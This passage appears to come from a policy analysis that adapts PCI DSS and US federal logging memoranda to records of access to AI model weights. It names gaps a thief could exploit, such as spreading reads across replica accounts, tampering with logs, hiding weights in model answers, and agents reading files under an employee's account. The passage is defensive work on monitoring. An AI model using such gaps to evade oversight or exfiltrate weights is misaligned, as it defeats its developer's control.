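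A serving cluster is different because its 500 servers are nearly identical and start from the same template, so logging that works on one should work on the others. Logging the last 50 servers should cost about as much per server as logging the first 50. Every server also holds the same valuable model weights, so the developer cannot justify a gap by arguing that the unlogged servers are unimportant.

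A rule for weights should aim to have logging on every machine that holds them. Coverage won't be perfect at every moment, because logging software will occasionally crash somewhere in a fleet of 500 servers. The rule could give the developer a short time, perhaps an hour, to repair the logging or take the server out of service. The percentage of machines with working logging would still be a reasonable measure for office laptops and other equipment that neither holds weights nor controls access to them.

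### Starting from the protected data

PCI DSS avoids the averaging problem because it starts from the card data and works outwards. PCI SSC defines the scope in a way that a developer could apply to weights in three steps:

1. **Find everything that stores, processes or transmits the data.** For the developer, this means the central store, all 500 servers, the backups, the researchers' machines that load checkpoints, and the network equipment that carries the files between them.
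2. **Add everything with unrestricted connectivity to those systems.** An office server that can connect freely to the serving cluster is in scope even if it has never held a weight file.
3. **Add everything that could affect the data's security.** This includes the system that checks users' identities, the tools that deliver new software to the replicas, and the servers that collect the logs.

PCI SSC's examples of system components include containers, images and the tools that manage containers across a cluster. A developer that copied this definition would have to log its serving cluster from the start, whereas agencies under M-21-31 could wait to log cluster events until they attempted EL3.

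If a company's network has no internal barriers, the whole network is in scope. PCI SSC strongly recommends segmentation, which means isolating the systems that handle card data from the rest, but does not require it. A system is out of scope only if it could not affect the security of the card data even after an attacker had taken it over. An assessor must verify that the separation is adequate.

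An AI developer's payroll system could probably pass this test and so be out of scope. A researcher's laptop that can start jobs on the serving cluster would be in scope even if the researcher had never downloaded a checkpoint, because an attacker who controlled the laptop could start a job that copied the weights.

Segmentation would narrow the logging requirement less for an AI developer than for a shop. A shop can confine card data to a few payment systems because most of its business does not need card numbers. An AI developer trains, tests and sells models, so many of its most important systems need the weights. PCI SSC's advice to keep data in as few places as possible still applies. For example, researchers could run experiments on central machines instead of downloading checkpoints to their own.

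Under PCI DSS, encrypted card data generally remains in scope, and so do the systems that encrypt it, decrypt it or manage the keys. A limited exception covers outside companies that hold only encrypted data and cannot decrypt it. By the same principle, a backup company that stored an encrypted checkpoint without the key might be able to exclude the checkpoint from scope. The developer's key server would be in scope even though it holds no weights, and so would the replicas, which must decrypt the weights to use them.

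### Knowing where every copy is

Under this method, a forgotten copy and the machine that holds it fall outside the scope. PCI SSC partly addresses this problem through Requirement 12.5.2, which requires a company to confirm its scope every year. The company must identify every location and flow of card data, including backup and recovery sites, and document how it determined the scope. It must also maintain an accurate diagram of how card data flows across its systems and networks. The assessor then checks the scope separately.

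A year between checks is too long for model weights, because training software continually saves new checkpoints and researchers make modified versions of existing models. A copy made the day after the annual check could go unnoticed for almost twelve months, by which time the developer might have replaced the model. The registry of devices and locations in the EU's code of practice would supply much of the information that a PCI-style scope needs, if the developer kept it up to date.

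Stray copies are also harder to recognise than stray card numbers. A card number has a standard length and a check digit, so a company can scan its files for likely matches. Weight files have no such universal pattern. Their size makes them conspicuous, but storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two would shrink the hypothetical model from 2 TB to 500 GB, usually with some loss of quality. The developer could also compare a file's hash, a short value calculated from its contents, with the hashes of its known checkpoints, but converting the weights to another format changes the hash.

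A logging rule for model weights needs a clear definition of protected data. PCI DSS uses the card number, so a cardholder's name or a card's expiry date does not bring a system into scope by itself. A rule for weights should include compressed and retrained versions, because a thief could use them much like the original. If a model is stored as 400 files, it is less obvious that the rule should cover each one, since a single file won't run as a model. Covering each file would be safer, because a thief could collect them one at a time from different machines.

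PCI DSS also covers card data that arrives where it should not, such as a card number that a customer sends by email. The company can either bring that channel into scope and secure it, or securely delete the data and prevent it from happening again. This rule would also work well for model weights. If a researcher left a checkpoint in a shared test folder, the developer would have to either start logging access to the folder or remove the file and block further copies.

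The developer can use its access logs to check the scope more often than once a year. The central store's log shows which machines received weights, and the developer can compare that list with its inventory every day. A machine that appears in the log but not in the inventory indicates either a gap in the scope or a possible theft. The developer could also have the store refuse requests from unlisted machines. Neither measure would catch a copy made from a replica or a researcher's disk, because that transfer doesn't go through the store. Only logs from the machine that held the weights, or from the network around it, could reveal such a copy.

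## Which events must be recorded and what each record must say

Of the four documents, PCI DSS has the clearest list of events to record, and it requires six details for each one. M-21-31 has a longer list of details, but its minimum list leaves out the name of the file read. Under M-26-14, an agency must be able to work out from its logs which data was accessed and how much, but individual entries need not state either. SP 800-92 leaves the choice of events and details to the organisation. A developer could satisfy any of these documents and still be unable to tell which model a file belonged to or who had approved the access.

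### The events on each list

Under PCI DSS Requirement 10.2.1, a company must keep logs running on every system in scope, and seven sub-requirements list the events those logs must capture. The federal memoranda cover many of the same events, though less uniformly. The M-21-31 items below come from several categories of log, so an agency did not have to record all of them on every system.

| Events that PCI DSS requires in the log | Closest item in M-21-31 | Closest item in M-26-14 |
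|---|---|---|
| 10.2.1.1: all individual user access to card data | File and object access | Data accessed, modified or destroyed |
| 10.2.1.2: all actions by people with administrative access | Privileged commands and tasks | The identity behind each operation |
| 10.2.1.3: all access to the logs | Audit log access | None specific |
| 10.2.1.4: all invalid access attempts | Failed log-ons; unauthorised attempts to reach critical systems and files | None specific |
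| 10.2.1.5: all changes to accounts and credentials | Account, credential and privilege changes | Changes to privilege levels |
| 10.2.1.6: starting, stopping or pausing logs | Clearing of logs; changes to logging policies | None specific |
| 10.2.1.7: creation and deletion of system-level objects | The same, for virtual machine systems | Changes to equipment on the network |

Most of the PCI list would work for model weights with little change. If an intruder tries a dozen accounts before finding one that can open the checkpoint store, the failed attempts may be the earliest sign of trouble. PCI SSC includes access to the logs because intruders often alter them to hide their actions, and the stopping of logs because intruders often switch logging off first. Both tactics would be just as useful to someone stealing a model.

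The requirement on accounts and credentials is too narrow for weights. An intruder could give an outside account read access to the checkpoint store by changing the store's own policy, without altering any account. If the intruder used an administrator's account, 10.2.1.2 would still require a record of the change, but a rule for weights should list permission changes on the store. M-26-14's item on privilege levels is broader and would probably include such changes.

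The requirement on system-level objects has a similar problem. PCI SSC explains that malicious software often creates or replaces such objects to take control of a machine. A checkpoint is data, so saving a second copy in another folder probably would not count as creating a system-level object. M-26-14's item on data that someone "accessed, modified, or destroyed" comes closer to covering this. But copying a file involves reading the original and creating a new file, and the item clearly covers the reading but may not cover the creation. A rule for weights should require a record of both, because the new file's entry shows where the copy went.

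In SP 800-92, Kent and Souppaya advise each organisation to decide which events a component must log and how often, for example at every occurrence or only once in a set number of occurrences. Sampling is reasonable for routine network errors but a bad choice for weights. If the weight store logged every hundredth read, the thief's 400 reads would produce about four entries, and nobody could establish which files the thief had read the other 396 times. The 2023 draft by Scarfone and Souppaya keeps this approach and adds that organisations should decide which events a system must not log.

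### Access by people and access by software

The phrase "all individual user access" in 10.2.1.1 is harder to apply to weights than to card numbers. PCI SSC says Requirement 10 covers the activities of users. It gives employees, contractors, consultants and vendors as examples, all of them people or outside firms, and it excludes cardholders. A company could read "individual user" to include service accounts or to mean only people.

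The narrow reading does limited harm with card data. Payment software handles card numbers all day, but usually only one per transaction. People open the stored card numbers much less often but could do much more damage, so a rule about access by people captures many of the riskiest events.

Software does most of the reading of model weights, and each full load gives it the entire model. Suppose 20 researchers at the developer each load the whole checkpoint once a day. That makes 8,000 file reads, compared with 200,000 by the replicas. A rule that covered only the researchers would require records of about 4 per cent of the reads. Even those reads might go unrecorded, because researchers normally start jobs that read the files through a service account. The rule would also not require any record of reads by a thief who used a replica's account.

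A rule for weights should therefore require a record of every read by any identity, human or software. This is consistent with PCI SSC's reason for requirement 10.2.1.1, that access records can show which accounts someone may have compromised or misused.

Requirement 10.2.1.2 closes part of the gap by requiring logs of everything that people with administrative access do, including "any interactive use of application or system accounts". If an administrator signs in to a server as the replica's service account and types commands to copy the checkpoint, the company must record those commands. This resembles the theft in the example, where the intruder uses an account that software normally uses.

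The wording would not clearly cover an intruder who altered the replica's program to send the files out, because nobody would then be using the account interactively. It also may not cover a researcher without administrative rights who takes over a service account, because it is part of a requirement about administrators.

Interactive use is also hard to detect, because the central store receives much the same request from the same account whether a person or a program sent it. The evidence that a person was typing is in the server's log, which an investigator has to match with the store's. Kent and Souppaya warn that this can fail when the logs have no value in common. One log might contain a network address but no username, while the other contains a username but no address.

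### The details in each entry

PCI DSS requirement 10.2.2 specifies six details for every event on its list:

- the user's identification;
- the type of event;
- the date and time;
- whether it succeeded or failed;
- where it originated;
- the identity or name of the affected data, system component, resource or service.

The last of these matters most for weights, because it connects the entry to a particular file.

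M-21-31's minimum list is better suited to network traffic. M-21-31 required each entry to include, if applicable, a timestamp, a device identifier, a session or transaction number, the source and destination addresses, a status code and the response time. The list also includes the autonomous system number, which identifies the network an internet address belongs to and could help reveal a transfer to an outside company. Agencies had to add the username and the command "where appropriate".

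The minimum list does not include the file's name or the number of bytes sent. An agency's log entry could therefore show that a server had made a successful request to the checkpoint store without showing what it had fetched. Young's requirements for particular log categories partly filled this gap. The general cloud category included storage file-access logs and file hashes, and the category for load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, included bytes sent. Agencies also had to keep the text of each database query so that investigators could work out what data an intruder had taken.

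Of the eleven activities in Vought's baseline for M-26-14, four bear directly on a read of the weights:

- determining the identity used for an operation (item 5a);
- determining the source and destination network addresses (5b);
- identifying which items someone accessed, modified or destroyed (5c);
- determining the quantity and types of data affected during an incident (5i).

The memorandum separately requires accurate timestamps. It also requires automated alerts for all of these activities where appropriate, so an agency cannot leave them entirely to investigators.

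The advantage of this approach over a list of fields is that an agency can combine several logs, perhaps taking the file names from the store and the quantity from network equipment, without forcing every product to produce the same entry. The risk is that the agency may discover only during an incident that its logs cannot be combined. A sensible rule for weights would keep items 5c and 5i as the goal and also specify the fields needed to combine the logs.

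### Why naming a log product is not enough

M-21-31's category for Amazon's cloud lists nine products but doesn't describe the events each should record. One is CloudTrail, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that logs activity in a customer's cloud account. A developer could turn on CloudTrail and still have no record in it of anyone reading the weights.

AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* explains that CloudTrail by default logs operations on buckets (the containers that hold files in Amazon's S3 storage service), such as creating or deleting a bucket or changing its access policy. It does not log requests to read the files inside unless the customer turns on what AWS calls data events, which cost extra. Customers can also filter data events, so a developer could save money by logging only writes, but it would then have a record of each new checkpoint and no record of a thief copying the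 weights.

M-21-31 also required file-access logs for cloud storage, but an agency that treated the product names as a checklist could easily have left CloudTrail on its default settings, which omit those logs. The memo's category for Google's cloud was more precise because it included an instruction to enable the "Data Read" setting. AWS's *WKLD.07*, a page of security advice for customers, recommends logging data events for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data.

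A rule for weights should name the event, such as "every successful or failed read of a file that contains weights", and let the developer choose the product. PCI DSS requires assessors to examine both the log settings and the log data to verify that individual access is logged. A developer could run a similar test by placing a harmless file in each store, reading it, and confirming that the log has an entry with the right file name, account and time.

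### One read of one file

Suppose the developer keeps the checkpoint in S3 and has turned on data events. At 02:14, replica 137 restarts and reads file 212 of 400. The replica uses an AWS role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily.

The table shows an invented record of this read, based on the fields in AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. For M-26-14, "must support" means the agency must be able to work out the answer from its logs, even if no single entry contains it.

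| Detail | Value in the record | PCI DSS 10.2.2 | M-21-31 minimum list | M-26-14 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Role "weights-reader", session "replica-137" | Required | Where appropriate | Must support |
| Action | GetObject (read a file) | Required | Event status code; command where appropriate | Must support |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 02:14:07 UTC | Required | Required, to the millisecond | Required |
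| Result | No error code | Required | Required | Not specified |
| Source | Address 10.0.4.137 | Required | Required | Must support |
| Destination | The S3 service in one AWS region | Service name may suffice | Network address required | Must support |
| File | "model-store/run-88/part-212" | Required | Not listed | Must support |
| Request number | A unique code | Not listed | Session or transaction number | Session attributes |
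| Bytes sent | Not a standard field | Not listed | Not listed | Must support, for incidents |

SP 800-92 has no column because Kent and Souppaya let each organisation choose which details to log. They do mention that file transfer size is commonly logged and can help with security monitoring.

This record appears to include all six details that PCI requires. It falls slightly short of M-21-31, because the destination's network address would have to come from another log and the time has no milliseconds. The sample entries in AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts* also give times only to the second. Young allowed agencies to convert timestamps into the required format, but conversion cannot add precision the original lacked. The missing milliseconds hardly matter for weights, since a 5 GB file takes about four seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second.

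The missing information about the model matters much more. A reviewer can see that the file came from "run-88", but would need the developer's own registry to learn whether that was the company's best model or an abandoned experiment. If an engineer has since replaced the file, the same path may lead to different weights. The developer could tag each file with the model's name, but AWS adds tags only to records in specially configured event data stores, not to the ordinary logs that CloudTrail delivers.

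The reviewer also cannot be sure how much data left the store. CloudTrail leaves the response part of a record empty for read operations. A separate field for additional data varies by event and could contain a byte count, but AWS does not list one among the standard fields. If the file is 5 GB and the read succeeded, 5 GB is a reasonable estimate, but it could be too high because a program can request part of a file and a connection can fail midway. M-21-31's response time would provide a rough check, because a response lasting a tenth of a second at this speed could deliver at most 125 MB.

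A single entry also cannot show whether the same reader took all 400 files. Each event represents one request, and AWS warns that events do not appear in any specific order, so the reviewer would have to collect the session's entries and count the different file names. Counting entries alone could mislead, because if the software fetches each file in 50 pieces, 400 entries might represent only eight files. A careful thief could also read one extra file through each of 400 replicas' accounts, which would raise each account's daily total from 400 reads to 401.

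Finally, the record does not show who approved the access, and none of the lists includes approval. A successful read proves that the permissions allowed it, but an engineer might have set those permissions too broadly years earlier and forgotten about them.

### Tracing a service account to a person

The record identifies a role and a session, and a reviewer who wants a name has more work to do. As AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* shows, the record of an action under a temporary role contains no username for the person behind it. An investigator would have to trace the access in stages:

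1. **Find the credentials.** The read record may include the code of the temporary access key that the replica used.
2. **Find who obtained them.** A post on the AWS Security Blog describes searching for the earlier event in which someone took on the role and received a key with the same code.
3. **Keep going if necessary.** That event may lead to a person, but it may also lead to another role or to a server. For a server, the investigator would need its sign-in records and a record of who installed the software.

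The search can fail at any stage. AWS sometimes leaves the key's code blank for security reasons, and the server's sign-in log may be missing. NIST suggests in its draft outline for AI systems that each replica have its own account, which would narrow the search to one server but would not identify a person.

AWS offers a partial solution called source identity. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, administrators can require anyone who takes on a role to supply a text string that identifies the person or application. CloudTrail then includes the string in records of later actions, even if the user switches roles. An administrator must set this up first, and the developer should verify the string, because otherwise one engineer could enter a colleague's name.

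Source identity would work well for researchers. When a researcher starts a job that loads a checkpoint, the job's 400 reads could all carry the researcher's employee number. Source identity is much less useful when a replica restarts automatically at 02:14, because no person started it. Entering the engineer who set up the cluster would put that engineer's number on 200,000 reads a day without providing useful information about any of them. An accurate record would identify the read as automatic and cite the approved deployment, which is the decision to run this model on these servers.

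PCI DSS requires "user identification", and M-26-14 requires the identity "used for performing operations". The name of a role would plausibly satisfy both, so neither document clearly requires tracing access to a specific person or process. A rule for weights should require the developer to trace every read to a named person or an approved automatic process.

### The fields to add

A weight-access record should start with the six PCI details and M-21-31's session and device identifiers. It then needs six more fields:

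| Added field | Value in the example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, version 3 | Which model was this? |
| File hash and position in the checkpoint | A hash; file 212 of 400 | Were these the expected contents, and did the reader take the full set? |
| Bytes sent | 5,000,000,000 | Did the whole file leave the store? |
| Job number | 7731 | Which reads belong together? |
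| Who or what started the job | Automatic restart | Was a person behind it? |
| Approval number | Deployment approval 5520 | Who allowed this access? |

The job number would probably help most in detecting the theft. Suppose replica 137's account makes 800 reads in a day, twice the usual number. A reviewer could not easily tell a theft from a second restart without job numbers, which might show that 400 of the reads belonged to job 7731 and the other 400 to no job. Job numbers would also expose the thief who spread the reads over 400 accounts, because the reads without a job number would together cover every file in the checkpoint.

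Job numbers are useful only if an intruder cannot invent them. The scheduler, the software that starts jobs, should issue each number, and the store should check it before sending a file. An intruder who controlled the replica could still reuse its current number. The byte counts would then help reveal the extra copy, because job 7731 would have read 4 TB when a full load requires only 2 TB. No field helps detect a copy that creates no storage event, such as one made from a replica's memory.

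The developer could avoid repeating all six fields in each of the 200,000 daily entries by having the scheduler write one record per job with the model, who started the job, and the approval. That would make 500 records a day for the replicas. The record of each file read would then need only the job number, the file's hash and position, and the bytes sent. This division also fits the information each system has. Kent and Souppaya observe that applications are often the only possible source of details about their own activity, and a storage service has no need for data on which model a file belongs to. The developer would have to keep the job records for as long as the read records, since either set is much less useful alone.

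Recording this much detail creates a risk, because a log that links model names to file locations would be valuable to a thief. PCI SSC advises companies to store only essential information in their logs, and Scarfone and Souppaya tell organisations to check whether a log might capture passwords, private keys or access tokens. The developer can reduce the risk by identifying models with arbitrary numbers and storing the list that matches numbers to models elsewhere. It should also keep decryption keys and working download links out of the log, because anyone who can read the log might be able to use them to obtain the weights.

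## Ways of reaching weights that the rules do not cover

The federal and payment-card rules work best when someone reads a weight file from the developer's central store. Weights also exist in accelerator memory, backups, modified copies and partners' data centres, where the same rules often produce a vague record or none. Better wording would close some of these gaps, where the machines can already log the access, but not those where nothing in the machine produces a record. The main measure for the latter is to encrypt the weights and release the key only to hardware that has proved which software it is running. The developer can log each release of the key, but not what happens in memory afterwards.

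Investigators have little else to rely on if the access records fail. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that model theft falls largely outside existing incident-response frameworks and that there are no clear methods for detecting or attributing it.

The table follows a checkpoint from training to serving, then lists routes that involve other companies, physical hardware, AI agents or the model's answers.

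| Access route | Record that usually arises | Nearest borrowed provision | Where the gap lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory during training | None until the software saves a checkpoint | PCI DSS on volatile memory | Wording and machines |
| Central store | File read, if the developer turns it on | PCI DSS 10.2.1.1 | Wording on access by software |
| Transfers between servers; local copies | Network traffic; perhaps file access | M-21-31 file-access and network-flow logs | Mostly wording |
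| Accelerator memory during serving | The initial load only | PCI DSS on volatile memory | Wording and machines |
| Backups and snapshots | A backup job or disk copy, often without file names | PCI DSS on backups; M-21-31 on storage volumes | Wording |
| Diagnostic files | A crash or a new file | PCI DSS on memory dumps | Wording and machines |
| Fine-tuned, compressed or merged copies | A read and a new file, with no link between them | M-21-31 on container images | Wording |
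| Cloud providers and partners | Entries in the other company's logs | PCI DSS 12.8, 12.9 and A1.2.1 | Wording on who sees the logs |
| Physical access | Door entries, camera footage, repair records | PCI DSS on payment terminals | Wording and machines |
| AI agents | Ordinary access under someone else's account | M-21-31 on "non-user accounts" | Wording |
| Weights hidden in answers | An ordinary customer request | M-21-31 on web responses | Machines |
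| Parameters worked out from answers | Many ordinary customer requests | M-21-31 on web responses | Machines |

### Training and early checkpoints

During training, the weights are in the memory of the training servers, and no record of access to them is created until the software saves them to a file as a checkpoint. If the software saves a 2 TB checkpoint every hour for 90 days, it will create 2,160 checkpoints totaling about 4,300 TB, so the developer will want to delete most of them quickly. A checkpoint from the last days of training may be nearly as capable as the finished model, which would make it valuable to a thief.

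M-26-14's baseline may not cover file creation, so a log that followed it literally could show 2,000 deletions without showing how many checkpoints had existed. A reviewer needs records of both creations and deletions to match them.

PCI SSC requires companies to verify at least once every three months that they have securely deleted card data they no longer need. Using the deletion function in most operating systems doesn't count, because someone could recover the data afterwards. An AI developer could run the same check on old model checkpoints, probably every week because they accumulate quickly.

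### Transfers between servers and local copies

To avoid sending 1,000 TB a day from the central store, a developer could have 50 servers fetch the files and each pass them on to nine others. The store would then log 20,000 reads a day instead of 200,000, and its log would omit the other 450 loads. A server that restarts from a copy on its own disk also leaves no entry in the store's log.

This arrangement makes theft from the store easier to notice, since the thief's 400 reads would add 2 per cent to the day's total instead of 0.2 per cent. But a thief could also copy the weights from 500 other places, and the store's log would not record a theft from any of them.

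M-21-31's requirements for Linux servers covered much of this, and the memo also required network equipment to log traffic flows. A flow log shows which two machines exchanged data and how much, but not which files. If server 12 sent 2 TB to server 40, a reviewer would need to know whether the developer had planned that transfer. A rule for weights could close most of this gap by requiring every machine that supplies weights to keep the same records that the central store keeps.

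Some high-speed networks are harder to log because they let one machine copy data into another's memory with little involvement from either operating system. A file-access log may not record the transfer. The program that arranges the transfer can log it, but a different program might not. In that case, traffic counters on the network equipment would be the main evidence.

### Weights in accelerator memory

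Once a replica has loaded the weights, its accelerators read them repeatedly to produce text. If each replica read them 20 times a second, the 500 replicas would read them 864 million times a day. A log of these reads would be useless even if the hardware could produce one, because almost every entry would record normal operation.

Software and people, as well as the accelerators, may be able to read the weights on a server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the weights are ordinarily unencrypted in the server's memory and on the connections between its chips. The operating system can read them there, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. Another customer on the same server, or someone with physical access to it, may also be able to read them if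 they have enough control over the server. None of this reading goes through the central store.

PCI SSC does not require a company to encrypt card numbers in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The company must make sure that the memory stays volatile, and it should remove each number once the transaction or other business purpose is complete. This makes sense for a card number that a payment program needs for a few seconds. But a replica keeps its weights in memory all day, so the same rule would let the developer leave 500 complete copies unencrypted indefinitely. The rule's wording therefore fits weights poorly, regardless of what the hardware can log.

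M-21-31 has no category for accelerator memory, but some of its categories cover suspicious activity around that memory, such as privileged commands and new processes on a server. The memo also requires agencies to log the migration of virtual machines, including the source, target, time and authorisation. Moving a running virtual machine can also move the contents of its memory. These records might show that someone did something unusual on a particular server, but investigators would have to infer whether that person had read the weights.

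### Backups, snapshots and diagnostic files

Backup software reads all 400 files under one service account and writes them to another system. The central store logs the reads, but if someone later restores the checkpoint from the backup, only the backup system can log that restore. A snapshot copies a whole disk or virtual machine. Its log entry typically names the disk, not its files, so a reviewer who searched for file 212 would not find the copy.

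PCI SSC warns that companies often overlook backups, archives and removable storage when they look for card data. M-21-31 required servers to log when storage volumes and removable media were installed or removed. A rule for weights could combine the two by specifying that creating, copying, attaching or restoring any disk image that contains weights counts as access to them. Cloud platforms and backup products can generally log these operations already.

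Disk encryption alone is weak protection for model weights and an equally weak source of access records. PCI SSC no longer accepts it as the only protection for stored card numbers on servers, because the system decrypts the whole disk automatically for anyone with a valid account. The same rule covers tape backups and swappable drives in a data centre. The access records are weak because the disk may unlock once at start-up and stay unlocked for every later reader. A developer that instead encrypts each checkpoint under a separate key can log every request for that key.

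Diagnostic files are easier to forget. When a program crashes, the operating system may save the contents of its memory to a file, called a crash dump, so engineers can find the fault. A dump from a replica could contain some or all of the weights under a name like "core.4471". PCI SSC tells companies to check memory dumps, trace files and debugging logs for the most sensitive card data, such as verification codes, which they must not keep after a payment is authorised. M-21-31 required a record of crashes in web applications, but that record wouldn't show whether a crash dump contained weights.

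Inspecting every dump for weights would be difficult, so the developer could simply treat every dump from a server that holds weights as a weight file, with the same access records and a short deadline for deletion. Some harmless files would get more protection than they need, but that is a minor drawback.

### Modified copies under new names

Suppose a researcher compresses the model from 2 TB to 500 GB and saves the result as "test-small". The log shows 400 reads of the original and the creation of some new files, but does not connect them. A reviewer who later sees someone copying "test-small" may reasonably assume it is unimportant. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, and merging, which combines the parameters of two or more models, can create the same problem. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats compressed copies as a theft risk in their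 own right and discusses limits on internal data transfers as one defence.

The most useful template for a rule on these copies is M-21-31's category for the container supply chain. The memo required agencies to log the source of each container image, the changes between versions, where they deployed each container and which system it supported. A rule that required the same four facts about every model would let a reviewer trace "test-small" back to the original. CISA's Logging Reference Architecture now similarly asks agencies to log the lineage of their AI models.

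The software that makes a modified copy of the weights has to know which files it started from, so it can record them. The developer could then search its storage every day for large files with no recorded source. The search would find copies that researchers had forgotten much more often than stolen ones, but both are worth finding.

Developers have to judge how much to record for files derived from existing weights. One form of fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, which will not run without the original. The developer should record which model an adapter was made from, but could reasonably choose not to log every read of the adapter. A merged model should get the strictest treatment that applied to any of the models combined in it, because it may retain much of what made that model valuable.

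### Copies at cloud providers and partners

A developer that rents servers shares control of them with the cloud provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that a provider may prevent its staff from signing in to a customer's virtual machines but still have a control plane, a set of administrative interfaces for shutting down, copying or reconfiguring the customer's services. If a provider's employee copied a disk of weights this way, the only record might be in the provider's own log.

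M-21-31's list of logs for Google's cloud includes Access Transparency, which records what Google's own staff do with a customer's data. The lists for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds include no equivalent, so an agency that moved from Google to either provider could have lost this information while still meeting the memorandum.

A partner may also hold its own copy of the weights and offer the model to its customers. If a partner ran 100 of the 500 replicas from its own storage, 40,000 of the 200,000 daily reads would be in the partner's logs. Young and Vought both made agencies responsible for logs from systems that outside companies ran for them. A rule for weights could make the developer responsible for records of access to its weights wherever the weights are stored.

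PCI SSC gives much more detail about how to share the work:

- Before hiring a provider, the customer investigates it. The two then sign an agreement in which the provider accepts responsibility for the data it holds.
- The customer keeps a record of which requirements each side handles, and checks the provider's compliance at least once a year.
- The provider answers customers' questions about its compliance and about the division of responsibilities.
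- A provider that serves several customers on shared systems turns on logging for each by default, tells them where the logs are, and lets each see only its own.
- That provider must also support a prompt forensic investigation if a customer suspects a breach.

Almost all of this would work for weights. Logging by default would be an improvement, because AWS does not record file reads until the customer turns that logging on. The annual check is stronger than it sounds. A PCI customer may hire a provider that does not comply with the standard, but if the provider handles logging for the customer and cannot show that it meets the logging requirement, the customer fails that requirement too. Under the same rule, a partner that didn't log reads of the weights would put the developer in breach.

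The provision on shared systems gives customers the logs of their own environments, but it doesn't clearly give them a record of what the provider's staff do on the underlying systems. This is an important weakness for weights, because the developer might never see the logs of the provider's administrators, even though the provider must keep them and its own assessor may check them. Google's product shows that a provider can share such records.

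A provider can also try to remove its operators' access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of AWS's Nitro System, which AWS designed to prevent access by its operators and which a third party has reviewed. They caution that such controls can be hard for people outside the provider to verify. A rule should therefore still require the provider to report any operator access, even if it expects none.

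### Physical access to hardware

A person who opens a server or removes a disk from it may leave little trace in the server's logs. M-21-31 required a running server to record the removal of a storage volume, but a server that is switched off records nothing. The memorandum's table has no category for entering a data centre or opening a machine. Failed disks pose a similar problem, because they may still contain weights when a technician takes them away for repair or disposal.

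PCI DSS has a whole requirement on physical access, and PCI SSC includes badge readers and security cameras in its definition of system components. The standard's rules on payment terminals are the closest match for an AI server. Criminals sometimes replace or alter terminals to steal card numbers, so companies must inspect them periodically for signs of tampering, such as unexpected cables, changed serial numbers and damaged casings. Companies must also train staff to check the identity of anyone who claims to be there to repair a terminal.

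A developer could adapt this by recording every visit to a server that holds weights, with the technician's name, the machine, the work order and the serial numbers of all parts installed or removed. The visit log would be most useful alongside the server's own log. If a server went offline for 40 minutes and the visit log shows a planned repair, there is probably nothing to investigate. If nobody had a reason to be in the room, somebody should inspect the machine.

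Even good visit records can't show whether a technician read anything from a chip or a connection inside the server. Cameras and a second person in the room would help, but the server may not log such a read.

### AI agents working under other accounts

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line or a company's file store. It needs an account to open a file, and may use either a service account or the account of the employee who started it. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why two checkpoints behave differently. The agent starts six jobs that each load both checkpoints, producing 4,800 file reads under the researcher's employee number.

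A reviewer who asked about those reads might learn that the researcher had typed one sentence to the agent and did not know which files it had opened. A dishonest researcher could also copy the weights personally and blame the agent, because the log would look the same in both cases.

PCI DSS requires records of access by individual users and administrators. An AI agent is not an individual in the ordinary sense, although a company could attribute its actions to the employee who started it. M-21-31's top tier was clearer, because it required agencies to monitor the behaviour of "all user and non-user accounts" and to raise alerts about improper access to assets. M-26-14 requires logs that support detecting unusual "system or user activity". Both memoranda would cover an agent with its own account, but neither requires an agency to give it one.

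Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from AI companies, government and other organisations, who ranked frameworks for managing and auditing what agents may do as the third most important priority in AI security. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for agents and could profit from this recommendation. RAND had independent reviewers check whether such interests had influenced the paper, and the ranking came from the experts, so the conflict justifies some caution but not dismissing the result.

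The software that runs an agent can attach a separate identity to everything the agent does, so the gap is mainly in how the rules are worded. A rule for weights should require each agent to have its own identity, and require records that link the agent's reads to the person or approved process that set the task. If one agent starts another, the records should link the second agent's reads back through the first to that person or process. CISA already asks agencies, in its architecture, to log agents' decisions and actions. If the read records and the agent's log shared a job number, a reviewer could go from the 4,800 reads to the log and see what the agent had been trying to do.

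### Weights and behaviour in the model's answers

An intruder who controls a replica could try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers it sends to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this by checking whether the model could plausibly have produced each answer, allowing for the small variations that arise in normal use. The paper tests the method on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion in the running example.

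*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) extends this approach with a test that a developer can run after every answer while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit. Across four models, the test quickly detected every simulated attack that ignored the random seed (the number used to start a model's random choices). It was less reliable against attacks that took account of the seed. Some of those carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of a word), and the test had not detected them after 250 answers.

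Such slow leaks are a poor way to steal a large model. At 0.03 bits per token, a replica producing 10,000 tokens a second would need about 1,700 years to send out 2 TB, and all 500 replicas together would need more than three years. Checking answers can therefore be valuable even if it misses some attacks, but it can't show that nothing has leaked.

Customers can also learn about a model from its answers without breaking into anything, and a logging rule has to distinguish two ways of doing this. Parameter recovery means working out the model's weights from its answers. If it succeeds, the customer has some of the weights, so it is an access route. Distillation means training another model on the answers so that it behaves similarly. The new model has different weights and may be much smaller, so its owner has copied the original's behaviour without obtaining its weights.

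Gekker and colleagues include distillation under model theft, which is reasonable for a broad security agenda because a competitor could take much of a model's commercial value by either distilling it or stealing its weights. But a weight-access log is a bad place to look for distillation. If customers sent 100 million requests a day, treating each as access to weights would add 500 entries for every file read and make the important records hard to find.

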